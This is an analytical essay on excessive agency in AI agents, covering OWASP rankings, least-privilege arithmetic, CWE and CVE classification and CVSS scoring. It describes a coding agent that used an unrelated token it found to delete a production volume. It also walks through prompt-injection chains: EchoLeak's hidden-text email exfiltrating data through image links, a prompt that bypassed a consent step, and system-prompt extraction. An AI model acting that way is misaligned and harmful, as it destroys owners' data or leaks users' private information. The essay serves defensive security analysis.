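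The PocketOS agent was working for its owner, and no attacker told it to delete anything. A filter for malicious instructions would have had nothing to block, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could have made the same mistake.

The excess is fairly easy to see, though. The agent's task presumably didn't require destroying live data, but the token it found allowed that. The agent could also read a file that had nothing to do with its work. If nobody had to approve the deletion, OWASP would count that as excessive autonomy too.

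An owner might object that the agent was only trying to solve a problem, which is what people buy coding agents for. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, argues more generally in a ReversingLabs article that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do so, and that an organisation that restricts its AI for safety ends up with a weaker system that has more security holes. His remedy for excessive agency is "more agency", as long as people direct it at the right problem.

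This argument has some merit, since an agent that can only read logs can't fix a broken server. That shows some tasks need broad permissions, but it doesn't justify giving an agent permissions its task doesn't need. The PocketOS agent hit an obstacle, looked for a way round it and found one, which is roughly what self-repair looks like when it goes wrong. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have saved the data, but more freedom to act would not have.

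### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency has been on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications since the first edition in 2023, where it was LLM08. It became LLM06 in the 2025 edition and LLM03 in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August.

The definition has barely changed since the first edition, but some details have. The 2025 edition mostly replaces the term "plugins" with "extensions". In the mailbox example, the attacker now uses the assistant to steal sensitive information instead of sending spam. The 2025 edition also adds a compromised fellow agent to the possible sources of a prompt injection, since developers had begun to build systems in which several agents work together.

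A more important change is that OWASP's 2025 edition recommends that a person approve only high-impact actions before the agent takes them, whereas the first edition recommended approval for all actions. The narrower advice is more realistic, because an assistant that asks before opening each email is of little use, but it leaves the developer to decide which actions are high-impact.

The category also absorbed part of insecure plugin design, which was a separate entry on the first list. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing tools, OWASP dropped that entry in 2025 and divided the risks it covered between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from.

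The 2026 edition has 122 pages, up from 46, but Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) finds the same three causes and few changes to the remedies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports a definition from the new edition that matches the 2025 one almost word for word.

Respan does describe more specific advice that developers should keep credentials and the ability to change anything in trusted code, and send privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine that rechecks the intent and arguments when each call runs. The 2025 edition already recommended that downstream systems check every request against policy. Ordinary code can recheck arguments well enough, but checking intent is harder because the code would have to determine whose instruction led to the call.

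Because of the renumbering, someone reading an old report that gives an entry's number without the year could now look up the wrong entry. Respan points out that "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption, the risk of runaway computing costs, in 2026.

### What the 2026 ranking measures

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by a vote among practitioners. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them (about 86%) had enough detail to sort.

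The vote made up three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. OWASP's project leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differed widely.

A made-up example shows how strongly this favours the vote. Suppose each category gets one score from the vote and one from the incidents, both between 0 and 1. A category with a perfect score from the vote and no incidents at all gets

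0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75,

and so beats a category that scores 0.7 on both. Something like this happened to prompt injection. It kept first place, though on incidents alone it would have fallen out of the top ten.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the same reasoning could explain away any low count. The way incidents are sorted may also lower the count. If an email tricks an assistant into forwarding private messages, the incident could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or disclosure of sensitive information, and a classifier that has to choose one category leaves the incident out of the other two totals.

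The expert vote and the incident record seem to have largely agreed on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, technology chief of Zenity, which backs the project and has an interest in the subject, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) repeats the point, but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the two "fully agree". Probably both the vote and the incidents placed excessive agency above its old sixth place, but not at exactly the same rank.

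The move to third place is decent evidence that practitioners are more worried about what agents can do, and that real incidents give them some reason to be. It doesn't show that the typical agent now has more excess permission. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, also quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the rise to deployment. He says most early applications were simple chat interfaces, whereas agents with tools, memory and permissions had become normal by 2026. If companies run ten times as many agents, the number of incidents will go up even if they are no more careless with each one.

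CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* goes further and calls the move "the clearest signal that loss now concentrates in autonomy". The ranking can't support that claim, because three quarters of it is opinion, the rest records incidents rather than money lost, and autonomy is only one of the three causes.

Vulnerability databases list only flaws that somebody accepted as vulnerabilities. An unused permission, such as the mail assistant's power to delete, rarely qualifies, so the record also contains few of the most disputed cases.

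Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in the vote, but it ranks near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Its 2026 entry covers wrong output that leads to a wrong action, such as a tool call based on a model's error about a system. If that call deletes something, the error belongs under misinformation and the unneeded permission to delete belongs under excessive agency. The misinformation count may therefore include some of the harm from excess permission, particularly harm that involves no attacker.

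### How the agentic list divides the ground

OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Invicti, the language-model list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act on other systems, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions.

By that test, the mail assistant belongs at least partly on the agentic list, even though OWASP's best-known version of it appears under excessive agency. Respan notes that many real incidents are borderline and that OWASP advises people to read both lists.

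The agentic list has no single entry for excessive agency, but covers most of it under two entries, "tool misuse and exploitation" and "identity and privilege abuse". Tool misuse covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool harmfully. Identity and privilege abuse covers an agent that gains or passes on authority it shouldn't, for example by inheriting another agent's credentials or carrying out a request from someone who lacks the right to make it.

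The theft from the mailbox is tool misuse, because the token permitted sending. The employee's use of the company's agent to obtain everyone's salary is privilege abuse. PocketOS involves some of both, because the agent picked up a token meant for something else and then made a call that the token allowed.

This division separates the confused deputy from other failures better than the older category does, but it is worse at isolating excess permission, because an agent can misuse a tool that it needs. For example, an assistant whose job is to answer mail can send a private document to the wrong person even if it has no unnecessary permissions. The excessive agency entry is still more useful to a researcher who wants to report the excess itself.

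### Granted minus needed

Excess permission can be written as a difference between two sets. Let G be the set of things the agent is permitted to do, and N the set of things its task needs. The excess is then

G ∖ N,

which means everything in G that is not in N. For the mail assistant,

G = {read, send, delete}
N = {read}
G ∖ N = {send, delete}.

If the excess is empty, the agent satisfies the principle of least privilege. An agent can also have too little permission, in which case N ∖ G is not empty and the task fails. Developers notice that failure immediately, but nobody notices excess permission until something uses it. This is probably the main reason permissions tend to grow.

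G depends on both the tools and the credentials. Let F be the operations that the agent's tools can carry out and P the operations that its credentials permit. The agent can do only what is in both:

G = F ∩ P.

This explains why OWASP can offer two repairs for the mailbox. A read-only tool reduces F to {read}, and a read-only token reduces P to {read}. Either one reduces G to {read}. Narrowing only the tool is the less durable repair, because the token still allows sending, and the agent can send again as soon as somebody connects a second tool that uses the token to send mail.

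A general-purpose tool such as a command line makes F enormous, so the limits on what the agent can do come almost entirely from P. P can also be larger than the developer thinks. At PocketOS, one of the credentials that mattered was in an unrelated file. A list of the tokens assigned to the agent might have omitted it, so a reviewer has to measure G by what the agent can reach.

The amount of excess permission also depends on how finely one describes the permissions. Suppose the owner's mailbox holds 20,000 messages, of which 40 arrived today, and the assistant's task is to summarise today's mail. If "read" is a single permission, a read-only assistant has no excess. If permission to read each message counts separately, the assistant can read 19,960 messages that it doesn't need and that a thief would want to search. The finer description is more accurate, but a service may not offer a token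 that limits access so precisely.

The size of G ∖ N is a poor measure of danger. An agent with fifty unneeded tools for looking up the weather has a larger excess than one with a single unneeded tool for deleting databases, but it is much safer. A useful review has to assess how much harm each surplus permission could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who could trigger it. The result therefore depends partly on judgment, even when both G and N are known.

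The measure also leaves out excessive autonomy. If the assistant's job is to answer mail, sending belongs in N and doesn't count as excess, whether or not the owner sees each message first. Excess permission is therefore narrower than excessive agency, because an agent with G = N can still have too much freedom in how it uses its permissions.

### When nobody knows what the task needs

G ∖ N is hard to measure because N can be hard to determine. A developer can write N down in advance for a program that does one job. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline clerk, for example, books and cancels seats every day, so the airline knows which permissions the job requires. But people often give agents tasks that nobody has fully described, such as "find out why the website is slow". The agent will need to read logs, and it may need to query a database or restart a server depending on what it finds there.

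N can also vary within a single product. Suppose a company sells the mail assistant for three tasks and gives it one permanent token that can read, send and delete.

| Task | Needed (N) | Excess (G ∖ N) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | read | send, delete |
| Answer a message | read, send | delete |
| Clear out old newsletters | read, delete | send |

Together the three tasks need all three permissions, so the product as a whole has no excess permissions. Yet the assistant has at least one unneeded permission during every task. A malicious email that arrives while the assistant is clearing out newsletters can still cause it to send email.

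A vendor and a researcher can therefore agree on every fact about an assistant but disagree about whether it has excess permission, because the vendor measures need for the product and the researcher measures it for the session. Under the vendor's measure, a permission can stop being excessive without any change to the software if the vendor updates the product description to include a feature that uses it.

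The session seems the better unit for security, because an attack happens during a session. It is also harder to work with, since someone has to determine N for each session. If the model does this, the attacker can influence the result. The most effective malicious instructions in Mellafe Zuvic's tests made N look larger than it was by presenting the unauthorised call as a necessary part of the user's task.

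N may not have a single value even after the task is finished. In OWASP's example, an application has to save some output to a file. The task needs either a tool that runs any shell command or one that only writes files, and either would work. Least privilege favours the file-writing tool, but a developer may have to build it first. A vendor can truthfully say that its agent needs the shell, meaning as the product stands today.

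Maccherone has a related objection to approving an agent's behaviour in advance. A reviewer can inspect ordinary software before it runs, but an agent generates its behaviour anew each time, so nobody can approve it beforehand. Maccherone concludes that organisations should invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. This seems reasonable for reversible mistakes, but quick detection comes too late for a deleted production volume or a stolen inbox. Uncertainty about N is also rarely total. Nobody can list everything a slow website might require an agent to do, but most owners could say beforehand that it won't require deleting the customer database.

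### How common excess permission is

An agent's owner can estimate N from the agent's records. If the mail assistant has read messages every day for three months and has never sent or deleted one, the owner can probably remove both permissions. Large cloud providers already offer tools that look for unused permissions on ordinary accounts this way.

The estimate can go wrong in both directions. An assistant that files a tax return once a year needs a permission that three months of records won't show. An assistant can also use a permission it doesn't need. If a malicious email had already made it forward some messages, the records would show that it uses its permission to send.

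An owner also has to know which agents exist. Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), argues that a company can't limit the permissions of components it hasn't listed, and that very few large companies have a reliable list of which AI components can act, what each can reach and who set it up. Mend.io sells software that builds such lists, but the point is sound, because without a list there is no G to compare with anything.

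Most published numbers come from surveys about consequences rather than permissions. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey that Dimensional Research conducted for SailPoint, which sells identity management software. In that survey, 80% of companies said their AI agents had taken unintended actions, 39% said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 23% said someone had tricked agents into revealing credentials.

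The 39% figure comes closest to measuring excess permission. An agent that gets into a system it wasn't supposed to use must have had some way in, which suggests that its real permissions were wider than its owner intended. But the survey counts organisations, so a company with 200 agents, one of which once opened the wrong database, gives the same answer as a company where every agent has an administrator's password. The 80% figure is an even weaker measure, because an agent can take an unintended action with a permission it needs.

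A direct study would take a sample of deployed agents, list what each one can reach, and compare that with what its tasks require. Listing what the agents can reach is laborious but possible. To determine what the tasks require, the researchers would have to make judgments about other people's products, and the vendors might dispute every one. Until someone does such a study, the claim that most agents have too much permission is plausible and consistent with the incidents, but unmeasured.

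### Excess and confusion compared

Excess permission and the confused deputy are separate problems, so an agent can have either, both or neither. In the broad sense used here, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it, whether a logged-in user or a stranger who wrote an email.

| | No confusion | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| **No excess** | Air Canada's chatbot gives a customer wrong information | Meta's assistant resets Instagram passwords for strangers, if relinking accounts was part of its job |
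| **Excess** | A coding agent deletes PocketOS's production volume | EchoLeak: an email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's data |

An AI system can cause harm with neither flaw. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave misleading information about bereavement fares. The chatbot used only the permission it needed to answer questions, and the customer was entitled to ask. The answer was wrong, and neither a narrower token nor a check on the customer's rights would have corrected it.

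In the PocketOS case, the agent had excess permission but was not a confused deputy. Checking who had asked for the deletion would have shown that it was the company's own agent, doing the company's work. Removing the agent's permission to delete volumes would have prevented the loss, probably without taking away anything it needed.

Meta's situation was roughly the reverse. If the support assistant's job included attaching new email addresses to accounts whose owners had lost access to the old ones, it needed the power that the attackers used. Meta could have removed that power only by withdrawing the service. The system lacked proof that the person in the chat owned the account. If the job did not include relinking, a narrower permission would have been enough, and the case belongs one row down.

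EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is harder to classify than it looks. According to Coralogix, an attacker hid instructions in an email as white text on a white background. Copilot read them, collected sensitive data from the user's context and put it into a web address. The software displaying Copilot's answer automatically fetched that address, as if it were loading an image, which sent the data to the attacker.

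EchoLeak is a clear enough case of a confused deputy under the broad definition, because the email's author used Copilot's access to information that the author had no right to see. Whether it also involved excess permission depends on what one includes in G. Copilot needed to read its user's mail and documents, and the attack used no tool for sending messages. But loading an image from an address the model wrote sends information to whoever controls that address. A reviewer who looked only at the list of tools would have found no way to send information and put EchoLeak in the row above.

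## Which link in an exploit chain is recorded as the vulnerability

An attack on an agent usually requires an exploit chain, a sequence of steps that each use a different weakness and together cause the harm. In the mail assistant's chain, the model obeys a stranger's email, the token permits sending, and nobody checks the message before it leaves. Someone recording the attack in a vulnerability database has to choose a title, a type of weakness and a fix, and these choices tend to draw attention to one step.

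The CWE catalogue has at least one entry for each step. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, also notes whether a record of a real vulnerability may cite each entry. MITRE calls citing an entry "mapping".

### Unnecessary privileges

Excess permission comes closest to CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". MITRE's *CWE-250* defines it as performing an operation at a higher privilege level than the minimum required, which creates new weaknesses or makes others worse. The mail assistant's power to delete fits this quite well. When the assistant reads a message using a token that also allows deletion, it has more privilege than reading requires, even if it never deletes anything.

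MITRE has adapted the entry to agents. It lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term and notes that agent designers might use components with more privileges than the user intends. It also marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI products but leaves its prevalence in mobile apps undetermined.

The alternate term covers less than OWASP's category. MITRE mentions excessive functionality and excessive permissions but not excessive autonomy, so a researcher reporting that an assistant sends mail without asking will need a different entry. MITRE also warns that the term might apply to several weaknesses.

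MITRE's definition compares a privilege with what the operation requires, but its note on agents compares it with what the user intends. A user who clicked through a consent screen probably had no intention about deleting mail, but a vendor can say that the click counts as intent.

MITRE allows records of real vulnerabilities to cite CWE-250. It is a "base" entry, the level of detail MITRE prefers for naming root causes, and MITRE classes it as a primary weakness, meaning one that exists independently of other weaknesses. A researcher can therefore name excess permission as the root cause of a vulnerability, but it is harder to show that there is a vulnerability in the first place.

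In one of MITRE's code examples, an app needs only its user's US state but requests the phone's most precise location when the coarse one would do. MITRE presents this as bad code even though the example has no attacker and nothing bad happens. An owner could likewise describe the mail assistant's token as having excess permission, but that would make it a weakness under CWE's definition, not yet a vulnerability under CVE's.

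MITRE rates comparing a compiled program with its list of permissions as a highly cost-effective way to find excess permissions. For a phone app, a tool can list the protected functions the code calls and flag any permission it never uses. This works less well for an agent, because the code contains a route to every tool, whether or not the task needs it, and the model chooses which tools to call while the program runs.

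### The FTP client

Another real case that MITRE lists under CWE-250 is a good argument for treating the privilege as the flaw. A client for FTP, a protocol for transferring files, had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write more data into a piece of memory than would fit. Attackers can often use such an error to make the program run their own code. On one operating system the client was "setuid", so no matter who started it, it ran with the rights of the account that owned the program file, typically the administrator's. MITRE comments that most FTP clients don't need extra privileges, "so an overflow is not a vulnerability for those clients".

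A user who exploits an overflow in their own ordinary client gains nothing, because the program already runs with their rights. On the system with the setuid client, the same exploit could make them an administrator. The programming error is the same in both cases, but there is only something to report when the client has extra privilege.

One argument treats prompt injection like the overflow. A model that obeys whatever it reads does little damage in a program with no tools, but a lot in one that can send mail. On this view, the permission to send mail turns a harmless defect into a vulnerability, so the report should name the permission.

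MITRE's comment makes sense if the attacker is the person running the client. But if a hostile server could cause the overflow by sending a long reply, the attacker would gain the user's rights, and even an ordinary client would be vulnerable.

The mail assistant is like the client facing a hostile server. The attacker is a stranger with none of the owner's rights, so even the one permission the assistant needs, to read the mailbox, is valuable to them. An employee who talks to a company's agent is more like the FTP user, because the employee gains only the rights that the agent has and the employee lacks.

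In both cases the danger comes from the difference between the program's rights and the attacker's. Cutting permissions to what the task needs reduces that difference but often doesn't remove it.

### The confused deputy

The difference between the program's rights and the attacker's is the subject of CWE-441, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')". According to the text in CVE Find's *CWE-441 Detail* (2006), the weakness occurs when a product receives a request and forwards it to an outside party without sufficiently preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source. Since programs often forward requests for good reasons, this becomes a vulnerability only under three conditions:

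1. The product has different privileges or access from whoever sent the request.
2. The attacker can't make the request to the target directly.
3. The attacker can create a request that the product does not explicitly intend to forward on the requester's behalf.

The mail assistant seems to meet all three of CWE-441's conditions. It has access to the mailbox and the stranger doesn't, the mail service would refuse the stranger's own request, and nobody designed the assistant to take orders from strangers. Siu and colleagues' formal condition excludes it because its owner is entitled to everything it does, but CWE-441 has no such requirement.

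The Tymshare compiler fits the entry less neatly, even though the entry cites Hardy's paper. The compiler opened a file on its own machine and didn't pass a request to an outside party. Most of the examples CVE Find reproduces involve networks, such as one in which an attacker uses an FTP server to connect to other machines. A newer wording, in CyStack's *CWE-441*, describes an attacker who misuses one victim's authority to target another. That wording doesn't quite fit the mail assistant, where the authority and the stolen mail belong to the same person.

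According to the entry's own notes, the same description arguably applies to most flaws that an attacker has to exploit actively. In SQL injection, for example, the program already has permission to query the database, and the attacker gets it to run a different query. If most attacks fit the description, a vendor who reads "confused deputy" in a report learns very little about what to change.

This is probably why MITRE is cautious about the use of CWE-441. The entry is a "class", a broader level than CWE-250's, and *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, from the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists its mapping status as "Allowed-with-Review". MITRE asks people to look for a narrower entry first. One example is server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address that the attacker chose. That entry would suit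 an agent that a stranger can direct to internal web pages, but not one that forwards mail.

GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, from another vulnerability database, counts 294 records that cite CWE-441 anyway. One of those listed by CIRCL concerns Radius, a platform for deploying applications. Its controller read a container's name from a note attached to a deployment and didn't check whose container it was. An attacker could edit the note to name another team's container, and the controller would delete that container using its own high-privilege credentials.

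The advisory classifies this vulnerability as improper input validation and as a confused deputy. It doesn't cite CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges), although the attack would have failed without the controller's privileges. A controller that manages every team's containers needs the right to delete them, so the flaw to fix was the missing check.

The privileges did affect the score. The advisory gives 7.7 out of 10 for installations where several teams share one controller, and says that where only one team uses it, the attacker could only disrupt their own service.

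Some Snowflake database drivers had a similar problem. They attached a cloud identity token to login requests without checking that the address belonged to Snowflake, so an attacker who could change the connection settings could collect the token. According to the record, any damage beyond Snowflake depended on the token's lifetime and on what the identity was permitted to do. Snowflake fixed the problem by restricting the addresses and didn't change the permissions, which each customer sets.

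Flaws in AI agents are also recorded under CWE-441. In one 2026 record that CIRCL lists, the open-source agent OpenClaw retrieved messages from a Microsoft Teams thread that its list of allowed senders should have filtered out. That flaw scored 5.4. It was easier to report than the mail assistant's flaw because OpenClaw had an explicit rule about senders that it broke.

### Missing checks and prompt injection

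Three other entries cover the parts of the chain where a check failed or was missing. CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", applies when a product doesn't check whether an actor is authorized when the actor tries to use a resource or perform an action. It fits the company agent that shows an employee everyone's salary, because nothing checks whether the employee may see the HR database.

CWE-862 fits the mail assistant less well, because the mail service did check the token and the token was valid. To use it, a researcher has to argue that the email's author was the real actor and that the host should have checked that person's rights. A vendor can answer that the assistant was the actor and that its owner had authorized it.

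Using CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", avoids that argument. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* applies this entry to a product that uses an AI component it cannot directly control and doesn't sufficiently check that the component's output matches the intended security, content or privacy policy. A tool call is model output, and the mail assistant's host executed one without checking it. This looks like the best entry for the missing check, though the researcher still has to say what the intended policy was.

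Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. The definition, reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies the flaw under command injection, an older family in which a program treats data as commands.

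Older injection flaws usually have a reliable fix. For example, a program can send a database the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never reads the data as part of the query. But according to CWE-1427, a model often cannot tell which language in its prompt is malicious.

MITRE also warns people who cite CWE-1427 that the root cause may lie elsewhere. One of its examples is a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The attack on the mail assistant is an indirect injection, so MITRE's guidance leaves open whether the assistant's flaw should be classified as prompt injection.

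As of mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed only 29 records under this entry, and they are varied. One describes a flaw in OpsTree REMS, scored 4.3, that let a logged-in user get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. An older record, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, which hosts software projects. The agent's powers hardly matter in the REMS case, but the GitLab attack needed a system with access to private content.

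Strands Agents Tools includes a tool that lets an agent run Python code after a person consents. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass the consent step by passing the `non_interactive_mode` setting through a second tool. Amazon filed this as CWE-1427, which leaves out the more useful detail that the consent step could be bypassed.

The attacker got in through the prompt. But a consent step that a model can switch off is faulty even without an attacker, because the model might switch it off by mistake. Someone searching the database by CWE for broken approval steps would not find this record.

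### The AI view and CWE 5.0

In April 2026, MITRE added a "view" to the CWE catalogue, in version 4.20, for weaknesses it considers unique to AI products or common in them. The view contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, including CWE-250, CWE-862, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 but not CWE-441.

The view may omit CWE-441, the confused deputy, because it mostly lists narrower weaknesses. Of its 17 entries, 13 are narrower than CWE-441, including server-side request forgery, which is a kind of confused deputy. The omission therefore doesn't necessarily mean that excess permission matters more for AI than the confused deputy does. A view also only groups entries for readers, so a vulnerability record can cite CWE-441 whether or not the view includes it, but can't cite the view itself.

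MITRE says in a note on the view that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities come down to weaknesses found in most kinds of software. In *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, MITRE advises asking whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that appears in an AI product. Excess permission is plainly a general weakness, since MITRE's references for CWE-250 go back to Saltzer and Schroeder.

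CWE 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 16 new weaknesses, but most of the announcement is about the data format. Entries can now record the stage of AI development at which a weakness arises, and MITRE can mark two entries as overlapping. Marking overlaps could be useful for CWE-250, which MITRE already describes as possibly overlapping with two other entries about privileges.

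MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* keeps the AI view and has no separate view for agents. It changes only the examples in the entry for prompt injection. MITRE expects to revise the AI view often, so researchers should check the current version before citing it.

### What the CVE Program asks for

The CVE Program addressed AI in a February 2025 post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, which MITRE's AI view cites. The program's 2026 rules have no separate test for AI products, so a researcher still has to show a violated security policy and an effect.

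The mail assistant's chain would most likely get a single record, because its links depend on each other. That record can cite several weaknesses, as does a record for the login software Better Auth, which cites four, including the confused deputy and missing authorization. MITRE provides a precedent for including excess permission (CWE-250). It lists a case in which an application with high privileges let a user specify a restricted file, then leaked the file's contents in an error message. MITRE calls this a composite, a set of weaknesses that must all be present at once, and names CWE-250 as one of them.

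A vulnerability record can include the excess permission. In practice, the title and the fix matter more, because a customer who reads "prompt injection in mail assistant, fixed in version 2.1" will install version 2.1 and leave the token's excess permissions unchanged.

Most incidents may never be recorded as vulnerabilities. OWASP's round-up of AI incidents from early 2026 covered eight, and only one had a CVE identifier. Eight hand-picked cases can't give a reliable rate, and a missing identifier doesn't mean that somebody rejected a report. The CVE system usually excludes agents that companies build for themselves, as well as a single customer's careless choice of token. Still, these cases suggest that anyone who studies agents only through CVE records will miss much of what goes wrong.

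### Four accounts of the same chain

People can agree on what happened to the mail assistant's owner and still disagree about which link in the chain was the vulnerability. A useful way to compare their answers is to ask which single change would break the chain, who could make it, and whether it would also stop the next attack.

The table splits the chain into the records a researcher might file.

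| Flaw named in the record | CWE entry | Single change | Who could make it | Does it stop the next attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys the email | CWE-1427 | The model ignores the instruction | Model's maker, partly the assistant's developer | Not reliably |
| The host sends without a check | CWE-1426 or CWE-862 | The host checks the recipient or asks the owner | Host's developer | Yes, for that tool, if the check is sound |
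| The token permits sending and deleting | CWE-250 | A read-only token | Assistant's developer, sometimes the owner | Yes, for sending and deleting |
| The service can't tell who asked | CWE-441 | The assistant passes on the requester's identity | Assistant's developer and the mail service | Yes, but the assistant would have to know who asked |

**The injection is the flaw.** This is the most natural reading, because the email is the only thing the attacker supplied. It also covers harm that involves no tool, such as a summary that tells the owner to ring a fraudster's number. But it is little help against the next attack, because a new wording may still succeed after a developer blocks one malicious email or trains a model to resist a whole family of them, as it did in Mellafe Zuvic's paired tests.

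A fix for one injection can still be useful. CIRCL's GitLab record lists the versions in which the attack no longer works, and users of those versions are better off. But they would be wrong to conclude that the assistant now resists injection in general.

Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, argues that prompt injection usually only delivers the attack, and that the vulnerability is what the application allows the injected text to cause. The mail assistant's vulnerability is that it can send private mail to an unknown address without any check.

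This account does well on the test because the host's developer can add the check without waiting for a better model. If the check is ordinary code, it will work however the next email is worded. It also works for an assistant that needs permission to send email because it answers mail. Its weakness is that a developer has to find every action worth guarding, including ones that don't look like actions. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when an application loaded an image, and few developers would have listed image loading among the agent's tools.

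The right check can also be hard to define. A list of approved recipients won't work if the owner wants to be able to write to anyone, and the vendor may ask the researcher which rule the assistant broke.

**Nobody can fix the susceptibility itself.** Michael Bargury of Zenity holds that models will remain open to injection, so reporting each instance misleads people. A record that lists a fixed version implies that the defect is gone, when the fix only blocks one way of exploiting it. Separate records of this kind would all describe the same property of language models.

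The objection seems right about the model, and the wording of CWE-1427 largely supports it, but it is less convincing as a reason not to file a CVE record. The CVE Program doesn't require a fix, and a record can warn customers to limit what a product can reach. The catalogues' different roles also partly answer the objection, since CWE can describe the general susceptibility once while CVE records the products in which it leads to a particular harm. Under that division, a CVE record that a model obeyed some text adds little unless it also describes a harm customers can guard against, such as a stranger being able to take the owner's mail.

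No single repair to the mail assistant follows from Bargury's argument, but the argument is a reason to look at the other links first, since those can be fixed.

**The excess permission is the flaw.** A read-only token breaks the chain, and the developer can switch to one without help from the model's maker or the mail service. It also blocks later attacks of this kind, however well the attacker writes the email, and prevents the model from forwarding or deleting mail by mistake. For an assistant that only summarises, it is hard to think of an easier change that prevents as much harm.

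But once the owner also wants the assistant to answer mail, a report that lists the permission as the vulnerability offers no fix. The original report may still be right about the summariser, but a vendor who plans to add a reply feature soon has a fair reason to prefer Thacker's account. A narrow token also doesn't stop data from leaving by routes that don't use the token, and CVSS scores show how much that matters.

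### Scoring the mail assistant

CVSS version 3.1 is still common in CVE records, though many now also have a version 4.0 score. The REMS flaw, for example, scored 4.3 under version 3.1 and 5.3 under version 4.0.

A CVSS version 3.1 score combines how easy the attack is with how much harm it does. The ease depends on four ratings: where the attacker can attack from (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs beforehand (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The harm depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A).

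Suppose the assistant summarises new mail automatically. The attacker can send an email from anywhere, needs no account, and needs no help from the owner. If the scorer also rates the complexity as low, the first part is

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
= 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The token doesn't affect this number. The attacker sends the same email to the same address whatever the assistant may do afterwards. The harm is

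Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where each loss counts as 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

With the wide token, the attacker can obtain private mail, so the loss of confidentiality is high. The attacker can also send mail in the owner's name and delete messages. CVSS treats deleted data as a loss of integrity, because availability refers to the service, which keeps running. Integrity is therefore high and availability is unaffected:

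Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1] ≈ 5.18
Score = 3.89 + 5.18, rounded up = 9.1.

A read-only token removes the power to send and delete. The model may still follow the instructions in the email, but it can only write a misleading summary, which is a low loss of integrity. If the application showing the summary also loads images from any web address the model writes, as in EchoLeak, the attacker can have the model put private text into such an address, and the loss of confidentiality is high again.

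| Version of the assistant | Confidentiality | Integrity | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for reading, sending and deleting | High | High | 5.18 | 9.1 (critical) |
| Read-only token | None | Low | 1.41 | 5.3 (medium) |
| Read-only token, but images load from any address | High | Low | 4.22 | 8.2 (high) |

If the data has no other way out, the narrow token lowers the vulnerability from critical to medium. A vendor might even say that a misleading summary isn't a security matter, which would bring the score to zero. If the image path is open, the same token lowers the score by less than one point, and the owner's mail could still reach a stranger even though the developer did what OWASP recommends.

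These scores depend on debatable choices. If the owner has to ask for each summary, the attack needs a user's action and the wide token scores 8.1. If the scorer decides that the attack is complex because the model obeys only some of the time, the wide token scores 7.4. That choice would be defensible for a very resistant model, but an attacker can send many emails, and both November 2026 injection records that CIRCL lists rate the complexity as low.

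The scores also depend on counting the assistant and the mailbox as one system. CVSS scores a flaw higher when it harms a second system under separate control, so a scorer who counts the mail service as a separate system would get 10.0, 5.8 and 9.3. The order and the conclusion about the image path would stay the same.

### Why the excess permission has no score of its own

Without the injection, all that remains to score is the fact that the token permits deletion. The scorer has to say where the attacker is, what the attacker does and what is lost, but can't answer because nobody has found a way to make the assistant delete anything. With no loss to enter, the impact is zero, which makes the score zero.

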